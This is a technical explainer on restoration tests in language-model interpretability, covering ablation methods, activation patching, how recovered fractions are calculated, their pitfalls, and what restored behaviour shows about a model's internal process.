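# Restoration tests in interpretability: recovering a model's behaviour and recovering its process

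## Removing and restoring parts of a language model

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. In a restoration test, one of the field's standard experiments, a researcher damages part of a model's internal computation, restores some of it, and measures how much of the model's behaviour returns. For example, a language model might complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", stop doing so when a researcher changes some of its internal values, and start again when the researcher restores a small group of them. This suggests that the group is important for the answer. Researchers have used this reasoning to study how models recall facts, do arithmetic and keep track of names in a sentence.

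Behavioural recovery is the return of the model's output or task score. Process-level recovery is the return of the intermediate steps the intact model uses to reach that output, and of their effects on one another. A model can recover its answer without recovering this process if it reaches the answer through different steps.

### From tokens to logits

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention block consists of several parallel attention heads. At each token position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted sum of information from them, and adds the result to the current position.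 This is how information moves from one token to another. The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the numbers at that position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. The values between the two matrices, after the nonlinear function, are called neurons.

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, present all of this as a series of additions to a running total, the residual stream. In simplified notation, the stream at one token position after layer *l* is

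$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + \text{attention}^{l} + \text{MLP}^{l}$$

where the MLP takes as its input the total that already includes the attention output. Researchers speak of components "reading from" the stream and "writing to" it. On the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability articles, the words have a plain mathematical meaning: to read is to take a linear projection of the stream, and to write is to add something to it.

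After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream at the final position into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

The additive design makes restoration tests practical. A component is any part of the network that an experimenter can intervene on, such as a head, an MLP layer, a neuron or a direction in the space of activations, and its activation is the set of numbers it outputs on a given prompt. An experimenter can overwrite one component's activation without changing what the others have already added. However, later layers take their input from the total, so a change in one place can alter what every later component computes, and this causes most of the difficulty in interpreting these tests.

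### Four kinds of ablation

Ablation replaces a component's activation to remove the information it carries. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros. This is the simplest method, but zero has no special meaning for an activation, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. An attention head may add roughly the same vector on every prompt, and later layers may depend on that constant, so zeroing the head removes the constant along with the information. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average activation over many prompts, which keeps the constant. Resample ablation substitutes the component's activation from a run on another prompt, so the replacement is at least a value the component produces.

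In noise ablation, the experimenter usually adds random numbers to the input embeddings of the tokens that matter, such as those in the name of a landmark, and the damage spreads through the network. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) examines a version in which the noise has three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings.

Zhang and Nanda showed that the kind of damage can change the result of a restoration test. They tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, on 145 pairs of prompts. They restored the outputs of MLP layers after either adding noise or swapping the landmark for a similar one. With noise, the effect of restoration peaked clearly around layer 16. With swapped tokens, the peak was two to five times weaker. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the network into states that ordinary text doesn't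 produce. Their evidence, which they call tentative, includes an early attention head in the smaller GPT-2 that normally helps the model detect a repeated name. Under noise, the head's usual attention pattern largely disappears, and it then scores as harmful on some measures.

The more recent *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) finds a narrower problem. It compares noise with neutral replacement words at nine measurement points, over 30 prompts. The paper's structural conclusions hold under both methods. The two methods agree in late layers but diverge in early ones, where the noise disrupts the inputs of particular attention heads, so early-layer results based on noise alone deserve the most suspicion.

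An ablation can also fail to remove the information it targets. For example, two coordinates of an activation may hold the same yes-or-no variable. If an experimenter deletes the coordinate used by a probe, a simple classifier trained to read the variable from the activation, that probe stops working, but a new one can read the variable from the other coordinate just as accurately. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives this example and reports the same pattern in every model and task checked. In a small transformer trained to track the depth of nested brackets, a probe had an accuracy of 1.000 before the deletion, and a refitted probe had 1.000 after it. The model still lost close to a third of its task accuracy when the first probe's direction was deleted, so a drop in performance doesn't prove that the information is gone.

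### Activation patching

Activation patching overwrites an activation in one run with the activation saved from another. In Zhang and Nanda's example it takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter saves the activations of the components under study.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" and no longer favours "Paris".
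3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but with one component's activation replaced by its saved value from the clean run. Later components compute as usual, on a residual stream that now includes the patch.

If the model answers "Paris" again in the patched run, the component matters for the answer. The experimenter repeats this run for every head or layer of interest and scores each by its recovered fraction. This is the share of the gap between damaged and intact performance that the patch closes.

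The choice of prompts determines which components the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" locates components that deal with the landmark, while patching between the Colosseum prompt and an Italian version of it would locate components that deal with the language of the text. The experiment cannot detect components that behave identically on both prompts, even if the model needs them. Some behaviours do not suit this design. *Weight Patching* (2026) argues that for instruction following, changing the instruction may change the meaning of the task, and the score of a single token is not enough to judge whether the model is following an instruction.

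The saved quantity must also be the same as the one being overwritten. Jiang describes how easily this goes wrong in Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, whose blocks return their own output and the residual stream separately. Saving only the returned residual stream captures the state one block too early, and the software gives no warning. At either end of the network, the relative difference from the correct state exceeds 0.90.

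The reasoning behind patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a set of methods for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) credits Vig and colleagues with popularising it for language models in 2020, through a method that scored the causal importance of neurons and attention heads. The central measure is the indirect effect, which is the difference in some output score between a normal run and a run on the same input where the experimenter sets one component to a different value.

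### Three experiments under one name

Researchers use the language of restoration for at least three experiments, and a score of 0.8 means something different in each.

Denoising, the procedure in the Eiffel Tower example, copies clean activations into a corrupted run. (The reverse, copying corrupted activations into a clean run, is resample ablation, and it shows what breaks the behaviour.) In denoising the prompt itself is corrupted, which affects every component whose activation depends on the changed tokens. A patch can repair more than the component it replaces. A component in layer 20 of the clean run computed its activation from clean versions of everything before it, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress, so copying that activation also brings in the results of earlier steps that remain corrupted in the patched run.

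Ablation reversal removes part of a model's computation and then restores it, without changing the prompt. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) zeroed selected attention heads at every token position, then restored their original activations at only some positions. One head in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, contributes to answering questions such as what time it will be some hours from now. Restoring its activations at the prompt's positions repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring them at the answer's positions repaired 6%. For a head involved in ordinary arithmetic, the figures were 2% at the prompt and 100% at the answer. The experiment shows at which positions the model needs a head's contribution, but not what that contribution contains. Quirke states that restoring a head's activations may repair the model's behaviour on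 the same prompt even if they don't carry a computation that would work in another prompt.

The faithfulness test starts from a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that a researcher proposes is responsible for a behaviour. The experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit and compares the output with that of the full model. The circuit's components still compute their own activations instead of receiving saved ones. But their inputs now include zeros, averages or values from other prompts, so their activations may differ from those in the intact model. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this change context distortion.

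The distortion can be large enough to reverse a comparison. Geng and colleagues built many equally sized circuits for a task in which a model completes a span of years and the second year must be later than the first. They then measured how often the circuit with the better faithfulness score in a pair did worse on new prompts. For the same circuits, this happened in 4.4% of pairs when removed parts were replaced with resampled values and in 53.4% when they were replaced with zeros. They also used resampled values to measure performance on the new prompts, which gives resampling an advantage here. Even so, a circuit's faithfulness score clearly depends on the method of ablation.

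### Why complete restoration is uninformative

A model's computation from a given layer onwards depends only on the residual stream at that layer. If an experimenter copies the clean stream into the corrupted run at every token position, all later layers repeat the clean run exactly, and recovery is 100%. After the last layer, copying the final position is enough, because the next-token logits are computed only from that position. This holds for any transformer and any behaviour, including behaviours nobody understands. The other two experiments have the same trivial limit.

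| Experiment | What the experimenter damages | What is original in the test run | When 100% follows by construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | The prompt, and everything that depends on the changed tokens | Selected activations from the clean run | The patch covers the whole residual stream at some layer |
| Ablation reversal | One component or a small set, on an unchanged prompt | The same components' activations at chosen positions | The patch covers every position |
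| Faithfulness test | Everything outside the circuit | The circuit's components and connections, though not necessarily their activations | The circuit is the whole model |

Complete restoration is still a useful check on the code, since recovery below 100% points to a mistake such as the Mamba mismatch. To provide evidence about the model, a test must leave something damaged or leave something for the model to recompute.

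The fractions of damage repaired by partial restorations need not sum to 1. When Quirke ablated the five heads selected for the time questions, restoring them at the prompt positions repaired 0.72 of the damage, and restoring them at the answer positions repaired 0.48. These fractions sum to 1.20, so some of the same damage could be repaired at either set of positions.

A patch can also be correct and have no effect, because later layers overwrite it. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) reports a case with prompts that present several options, each with a name and a description. The model was right on 90.3% of the original prompts and on 26.6% after the names were swapped. The experiment copied clean residual-stream states into the swapped run, one type of token and one layer at a time. Restoring the marker tokens before layer 13 had no effect, because the markers take in information from the names again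 in layers 13 to 16, and the names were still swapped. Restoring the name tokens worked only up to that same point. Together, the two partial patches show where in the network the information passes from names to markers. Restoring markers, names and descriptions together gave a much higher and steadier recovery score, at least 0.86 at every layer, but that score doesn't show where the transfer happens.

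## How the recovered fraction is calculated

Most recovery scores come from one formula. Let *m* be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong answer. The experimenter measures *m* in the intact model, in the damaged model, and in the damaged model after the patch. The recovered fraction is then

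$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{damaged}}}{m_{\text{intact}} - m_{\text{damaged}}}$$

The denominator is the damage to the score, and the numerator is the part the patch repaired. *R* is 0 if the patch leaves the score unchanged and 1 if it fully restores it.

In activation patching, the damaged score comes from the corrupted run, and Zhang and Nanda normalise the logit difference in this way. In ablation reversal, it comes from running the model on the same prompt with some of its components removed. Quirke uses the log-probability of the right answer as *m*. Removing five selected heads from Qwen lowered *m* by 1.875 on the time questions, and this drop is the denominator of *R*. It means the probability of the right answer typically fell by a factor of about 6.5.

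Circuit faithfulness has the same form. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), which looks for circuits behind subject-verb agreement, scores a circuit *C* in a full model *M* as

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where ∅ is the empty circuit, meaning the model with everything mean-ablated. This is *R* with the empty circuit as the damaged model and the proposed circuit as the patched one. The mean-ablated model is a sensible zero point because it keeps what all the prompts of a task have in common and loses what distinguishes them. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, chose this version because it gives the values 0 and 1 a clear meaning.

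Some studies leave out the baseline. One example involves a circuit in GPT-2 small that performs indirect object identification (IOI), such as completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". As Miller, Chughtai and Saunders explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), the researchers who found the circuit divided its logit difference by the full model's. This is the same as calculating *R* with a damaged score of zero, the score of a model with no preference between the two names.

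### A worked example

In the Eiffel Tower prompt, "Paris" is the right answer and "Rome" is the wrong one. Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 in the clean run, −2.0 in the corrupted run and 2.5 after a patch. Corruption lowers the difference by 6.0 and the patch restores 4.5 of that, so *R* is 4.5/6.0, or 75%.

The same patch scores higher on other measures. If the model could only choose between these two cities, the probability of "Paris" would be $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where *d* is the logit difference. This probability would fall from 0.98 to 0.12 and rise back to 0.92, a recovery of 93%. The model's answer would go from right to wrong and back to right, a 100% recovery in accuracy.

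The baseline matters just as much. Suppose the experimenter had ablated some components instead of changing the prompt, leaving a logit difference of 1.0. A restoration that reached 2.5 would then score 50%. Accuracy would give no score, because the ablated model still answers correctly, which makes the denominator zero.

| Measure and baseline | Damaged | Patched | Intact | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
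| Logit difference, corrupted prompt | −2.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 75% |
| Probability, corrupted prompt | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 93% |
| Accuracy, corrupted prompt | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Logit difference, ablated components | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 50% |
| Logit difference, baseline left out | 0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 62.5% |

### Faults of the output measures

Heimersheim and Nanda compare the common measures and trust the logit difference most. Components add vectors to the residual stream, and the logit difference is close to a linear function of that stream, so a component adds about the same amount to it regardless of what the other components have contributed. Subtracting one logit from the other also cancels the effect of components that raise the logits of all city names equally.

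The main problem with the logit difference is that it can rise because the wrong answer has become less likely. A corrupted model usually gives the wrong answer a much higher logit, so a patch that merely disrupts the model moves the difference towards zero. In the worked example, a patch that left the two answers with equal logits would score 33%. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise looking at the two answers separately.

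*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) tests patching on prompts that give a familiar word a new meaning, where the usual meaning acts as a distractor. One patch, at three token positions, restored the logit margin between the right answer and the distractor. It lowered the distractor's logit by 3.1 to 11.1, depending on the model. In four of the five models, the right answer's logit barely rose or fell (changes between +0.17 and −1.78), so the patch restored the margin mainly by suppressing the distractor.

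Probability has a different problem, because it depends exponentially on the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

Measuring a patch's effect by the probability of the right answer can hide components that lower it. In GPT-2 small, two attention heads make the right name less likely in the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Zhang and Nanda corrupted 500 prompts by swapping a name, patched one head at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. The logit difference detected both heads, but probability missed one. On the corrupted prompts, the model gave the right name a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03, and a head had to lower it by 0.027 to count. When Zhang and Nanda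 replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability started at 0.0005, and only the logit difference detected the two heads.

The measure can also change which parts of a prompt seem important. In Zhang and Nanda's factual-recall experiment with swapped landmarks, restoring MLP outputs at the last token of the landmark's name had 4.33 times the effect of restoring them at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise instead of swaps, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had the larger effect by probability but the smaller effect by logit difference.

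Log-probability avoids some of this but flattens out once the right answer is the model's top guess. Accuracy changes only when the right answer becomes the top guess, so if several components each contribute a little, the whole effect is attributed to whichever one happens to push the answer to the top. Heimersheim and Nanda consider accuracy more suitable for a final check on a finished circuit, to see whether the model still gets the answer right.

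### Scores above 100% and below zero

The formula does not limit *R* to values between 0 and 1. *R* exceeds 1 when the patched model favours the right answer more strongly than the intact model does, usually because the test has left out components that push against that answer.

Suppose the baseline logit difference is zero, some heads add 7 and others subtract 3, so the intact model scores 4. A circuit with all the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones would score 175%. A circuit with only enough helpful heads to add 4 would score 100%, even though it lacks almost half of the helpful contribution and all of the harmful contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem for judging circuits.

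*Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives the same explanation for faithfulness scores above 1, that the neurons outside the circuit suppress the answer on balance. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports an extreme case, in which a circuit for one kind of temporarily ambiguous sentence has a faithfulness of 3.48. Ablation reversal can also overshoot slightly. Quirke recovered 104% of the damage by restoring one head in a Llama model at the prompt positions only. The head's output at the answer positions stayed at zero, and perhaps its normal output there slightly hurts the answer.

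A negative score means that the patch made the damaged model worse. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* patched three activations, one of which came from the place where the prompt states the word's new meaning. When that activation was taken from a different item and the other two were left unchanged, recovery fell in all 142 cases, and the average became negative in all five models. The average drop was between 1.54 and 5.26, where 1 is the gap between damaged and intact performance.

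Whether an overshoot is good depends on what the researcher wants to know, so the *MIB* benchmark has two summary scores. Mueller and colleagues calculate faithfulness for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and plot it against size. The area under the curve is the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), and the area between the curve and 100% is the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD). A circuit that scores 175% improves the CPR but worsens the CMD. The CPR is suited to finding components that help with the task, and the CMD to explaining everything the model does on the task, including what harms its performance.

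Another remedy is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of every possible next token *t*:

$$D(P_{\text{intact}} \,\|\, P) = \sum_t P_{\text{intact}}(t)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{intact}}(t)}{P(t)}$$

The KL divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. The recovered fraction becomes $1 - D_{\text{patched}}/D_{\text{damaged}}$, which cannot exceed 100%, and overshooting now lowers the score. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the KL divergence also reflects much variation unrelated to the task. A patch could restore the preference for "Paris" over "Rome" and still score badly because it made "the" a more likely next word.

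The penalty for overshooting can also be very small. In the two-city example, the patch that reached 2.5 would score 98% in KL divergence. A patch that reached 5.5, which is 125% in logit difference, would score 99%, because the probability of "Paris" would rise only from 0.982 to 0.996.

### Averages that hide individual prompts

Suppose two prompts both have an intact score of 4.0 and a damaged score of −2.0, and a patch brings one to 1.0 and the other to 7.0. The recovered fractions are 50% and 150%, and their average is 100%, even though the patch restored the intact score on neither prompt. The CMD would not show this either if the experimenter averaged over prompts before calculating it.

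The recovered fraction also depends on whether averaging comes before or after dividing. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) averages the numerator and the denominator over the whole dataset, then divides once. Calculating a fraction for each prompt and averaging the fractions instead gives great weight to prompts with little damage. If a patch repairs 3.0 of the 6.0 damage on one prompt and adds 1.0 on another where the damage was only 0.1, the fractions are 50% and 1,000%, and their average is 525%. Dividing the averages gives 66%.

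Miller and colleagues found this problem in the IOI circuit. Averaging the fractions gave a substantially higher score than dividing the averages, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. Even the scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, so they advise testing the worst case as well as the average.

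Small denominators can also exaggerate differences between components. Zhang and Nanda re-examined a measure from an earlier study of arithmetic in the language model GPT-J. Part of that measure divides the change in the right answer's probability by that answer's probability in the corrupted run. The corrupted prompt contained different numbers, so this probability was usually tiny, and dividing by it produced an extremely sharp peak at some layers.

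### The choice of corruption

The same patch can recover twice as much after one kind of corruption as after another. In the IOI task, S-Inhibition heads influence where later heads, called Name Movers, attend. The Name Movers then copy the name they attend to into the answer. When Zhang and Nanda restored the S-Inhibition heads, the recovered fraction was 1.04 if they had corrupted the prompts by swapping a name, but 0.49 if they had used noise.

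The attention patterns may explain this. On clean prompts, the Name Movers give 0.58 of their attention to the right name. Under noise, they give 0.26 to the right name and 0.21 to the wrong one. The patch nearly restores the clean pattern after a swap but not after noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise also corrupts other information that reaches the Name Movers, which this patch doesn't correct.

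It is hard to predict which corruption will give the stronger result. Noise produced the sharper peak for factual recall, but for addition and subtraction in GPT-J, swapping the numbers produced a peak up to four times sharper than noise did. The choice of token also matters. In the IOI task, corrupting the second mention of the repeated name failed to reveal at least two of the three Name Movers, while corrupting the other two names revealed all three under almost every combination of method and measure.

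Patching several layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of patching each one separately. In GPT-2 XL, the peak effect for windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. A high score for a window therefore doesn't mean that any one layer in it recovers much alone. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers, swapping tokens where possible, and using the logit difference as the metric.

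### Six choices in a circuit ablation

A faithfulness test involves more decisions than a single patch. Miller and colleagues list six:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into layers, heads or neurons;
- whether to ablate whole components, the connections between them, or complete paths from input to output;
- which replacement values to use;
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some;
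- whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

They then varied the choices for the IOI circuit, whose discoverers had reported a recovered fraction of 87%. The original test used mean ablation on whole components, at the token positions that the circuit specifies. Ablating connections instead gave substantially higher scores. Ablating at every position lowered the scores, and so did resampling, although for connections the effect of resampling was not statistically significant. Some combinations scored above 100% and others below zero. The test that most closely matches the discoverers' description of their circuit, as connections at particular positions, had a median score well over 100%. Using more prompts to calculate the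 mean activations also raised the score.

Such differences arise partly because each ablation gives the scale a different zero point. In Pythia-2.8B, an open research model, Miller and colleagues also tested a circuit that recalls which of three sports a player is known for. Mean-ablating the entire model left its accuracy at about 33%, which is chance. Resampling left it at 0%, because the replacement values came from a prompt about a player of a different sport and pushed the model towards a wrong answer.

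The choice of ablation even affects which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer that they could check against a known answer, because its weights came from a program rather than from training. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The only useful information that one of its connections carries is each token's position, which is the same on every prompt. Resampling preserves this information, so the connection seems unnecessary, but zero ablation removes the information and the model fails.

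An earlier evaluation tested three circuit-finding algorithms, all based on resampling, against the circuit that is correct under zero ablation, and none recovered it completely. Miller and colleagues applied all three to connections and tested them against the circuit that is correct under resampling, and each algorithm recovered it perfectly. Comparing faithfulness scores across studies that use different ablation methods can therefore be misleading.

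### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a principled way to choose the replacement value. They argue that ablating a component does two kinds of damage, deletion and spoofing, and that only deletion shows how important the component was. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement itself, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or give later components contradictory information.

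Their method replaces the component *A* with the constant that does the least damage on average:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x,a),\, M(x)\big)\right]$$

Here $M_A(x,a)$ is the model's output on prompt *x* with the component set to *a*, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures that output's distance from the intact output $M(x)$. Li and Janson search for the constant by gradient descent, starting from the average activation. Since the constant is the same for every prompt, it carries no information about the individual prompt. Li and Janson also prove that no other prompt-independent replacement can do less damage, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and its average damage cannot be lower than that of the best constant. Any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

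The extra damage is large. Li and Janson ablated the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small one at a time on the IOI task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation.

Circuits also perform better under optimal ablation. Li and Janson searched for the best circuits of 1,000 connections and measured the KL divergence between their outputs and the full model's. With optimal ablation, the divergence was 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling. But the fitted constants can carry information common to all the prompts of a task, such as that the answer should be a name, so optimal ablation may help a circuit in a way that zero ablation would not.

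A gentler ablation can raise or lower the recovered fraction, *R*. In the worked example, a milder baseline lowered *R* from 75% to 50%. In a faithfulness test, *R* can move either way because the replacement values affect both the circuit's score and the empty circuit's score.

Li and Janson also applied their idea to factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They replaced the embeddings of the subject, such as a landmark, with fitted constants instead of adding noise, and then restored five attention layers at a time at the last token. The score is the fraction of the right answer's probability that is recovered, capped at 100%. It peaked at 42.6% for layers 30 to 34, compared with a peak of 20.2% under noise. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, which seem unimportant, it averaged 1.7%, compared with 7.0% under noise. Li and Janson fitted the constants to make the patched run as accurate as possible,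 which favours high scores. This could help explain the higher peak, but not the lower scores for the seemingly unimportant layers.

### Error bounds on an average recovery

Researchers usually report recovery as a single number from a limited sample of prompts. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, a paper from July 2026, treats that number as an estimate of an average over a population, which the experimenter must state in advance:

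$$\mu = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D},\; I \sim \Pi}\left[\,\text{clip}_{[0,1]}\, R(X, I)\,\right]$$

*X* is a pair of clean and corrupted prompts drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and *I* is the set of components to restore, drawn from the distribution $\Pi$. If the claim is about one circuit, $\Pi$ contains only that circuit. Clipping turns negative scores into 0 and scores above 1 into 1.

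Clipping prevents extreme prompts from dominating the average. Two prompts with recovered fractions of 50% and 150% average 75% after clipping, instead of 100%. But clipping also hides overshooting and harm. A patch that recovers 40% on half of the prompts and −40% on the other half has an unclipped average of zero and a clipped average of 20%.

Because clipped scores lie between 0 and 1, standard statistical inequalities bound the error in their average. With a fixed number of tests *n*, the estimate is within $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of the true average with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 2,000 tests and 95% confidence, that margin is 0.03. The bound fails if the experimenter checks the results as they arrive and stops when they look good, which is common in practice. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at all sample sizes at once. The simplest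 kind widens the margin at 2,000 tests to about 0.070. A more elaborate kind that accounts for how much the scores vary reduces it to about 0.005.

Asiaee applied this to IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small by restoring their clean activations in corrupted runs. The estimated recoveries were all between 0.959 and 0.972. The tighter method needed 102 tests to establish that the 13-head circuit's average recovery is at least 0.90, and 357 to establish that it is at least 0.95. The simple method needed 1,875 tests for 0.90 and could not establish 0.95 within 2,000. These bounds describe how precisely the experiment measured the average but, as Asiaee says, they cannot show that the chosen measure captures the mechanism.

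Each figure applies to a particular population of interventions, and the choice of population can change the figure much more than sampling error does. In another experiment, Asiaee compressed a layer of a digit-recognition network from 512 units to 256 and checked how often the compressed and original networks agreed after some of the remaining units took their values from another image. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the networks agreed 99.0% of the time under the best compression method. At a 50% chance, they agreed 68.9% of the time under the same method.

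The framework also lets an experimenter oversample interventions that seem likely to fail. The experimenter then weights each result by the intervention's probability in the stated population divided by its probability under the new sampling scheme, so the average still refers to the stated population. Testing many circuits and reporting the best one requires a different correction, because the best score is partly due to luck. The simplest option is to divide the permitted error probability by the number of circuits tested, which makes every interval wider.

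## What a restored answer shows about a component

If patching activations restores the right answer, those activations were sufficient to produce it in that experiment. Activations are necessary if corrupting them in an otherwise clean run makes the answer disappear. Sufficiency and necessity both depend on the pair of prompts and on the state of the rest of the network during the test.

Let $m(s, b)$ be the behaviour score when the component under test has its activation from run *s*, and everything that does not depend on that component is in the state it has in run *b*. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run (denoising) and copying corrupted activations into the clean run (noising) then measure two different effects:

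$$\text{denoising effect} = m(\text{clean}, \text{corrupted}) - m(\text{corrupted}, \text{corrupted})$$

$$\text{noising effect} = m(\text{clean}, \text{clean}) - m(\text{corrupted}, \text{clean})$$

Both tests change the same component, but one does so in a corrupted run and the other in a clean run. If the component adds 2 to the logit difference regardless of what the other components do, both effects are 2. If its contribution depends on other components, one effect can be large while the other is zero. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this asymmetry underrated and illustrate it with two logic gates.

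### AND gates and OR gates

Suppose components A and B both feed into component C, and only C affects the output. Each component is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the model gives the right answer when C is 1.

In an AND gate, C is 1 only if A and B are both 1. Denoising either input alone sets it to 1 but leaves the other at 0, so C stays at 0 and the answer does not return. Noising either input alone sets it to 0, so C falls to 0 and the answer disappears.

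In an OR gate, C is 1 if at least one of A and B is 1. Denoising A is now enough to restore the answer, and so is denoising B. Noising A has no effect, because B is still 1 and keeps C at 1, and noising B has no effect because of A. Patching C itself changes the answer in every case. (In their account of the OR gate, Heimersheim and Nanda write that "denoising" C restores the output where they mean that noising C breaks it.)

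| Patched component | AND gate, denoising | AND gate, noising | OR gate, denoising | OR gate, noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B alone | No effect | Breaks the answer | Restores the answer | No effect |
| A and B together | Restores the answer | Breaks the answer | Restores the answer | Breaks the answer |
| C | Restores the answer | Breaks the answer | Restores the answer | Breaks the answer |

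An experimenter who patches one component at a time will therefore miss A and B in an AND gate when denoising, and in an OR gate when noising. Patching pairs would find them, but GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs. Running single patches in both directions takes far fewer runs. In real transformers, an AND gate can arise when a later head depends on the output of an earlier one, and an OR gate when several heads perform the same function or a backup head compensates for a damaged one.

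The result can also depend on the prompt pair. If the corrupted prompt changes A but leaves B at 1, denoising A restores the answer even in the AND gate. A is sufficient for this pair of prompts, although it was insufficient for the pair that changed both A and B.

### The "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference between recovering a model's behaviour and recovering its process with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Only two components matter in this model. An attention head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words and raises the logit of "Prize".

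When the corrupted prompt is two random words, noising shows that the two embeddings, the head's output and the neuron's activation are all necessary. Denoising one component at a time restores the answer only when that component is the neuron. Restoring the head's output fails because the neuron also depends on the embedding of "Peace", and the corrupted prompt has a random word in that position.

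When the experimenter restores the neuron, the model answers "Prize" and the recovered fraction is 100%. But the embeddings in that run are still those of random words, and the head still copies the wrong one. The neuron has its clean value only because the experimenter put it there. The model has recovered its behaviour, but two of the three steps of its process remain corrupted.

Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that successful denoising identifies a cross-section of a circuit. A cross-section is a set of activations that together carry all the information the answer needs at some stage of the computation. This circuit has three:

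- the embeddings of "Nobel" and "Peace";
- the head's output and the embedding of "Peace";
- the neuron's activation.

Restoring any one of these sets gives 100%, so the score cannot show which other components belong to the circuit.

Path patching gives more detail because it changes only what one component passes to another. Restoring the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to bring back the answer, because the head then computes its clean output and passes it to the neuron. Noising preserves the answer only if it leaves both of those connections and the one from the head to the neuron clean. These three connections make up the whole circuit.

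### A cross-section that moves

In a real model, restoring the same tokens can be sufficient at one layer and useless at another. *Deneb-Vritra* shows this with a name-swapping experiment on its model, Laya, which has 28 layers and reads its score for each option at that option's marker token. The table shows how much of the right option's lead over its best competitor returned when the experiment restored one type of token at one layer.

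| Restored tokens | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Markers | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Descriptions | 0.02 | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

These figures come from 160 prompts of two types. On two other types, the change was slightly more gradual, with the markers at 0.70 at layer 16 and 0.88 at layer 17. An experimenter who tested only layer 24 might conclude that the names are irrelevant, even though only the names differed between the prompts.

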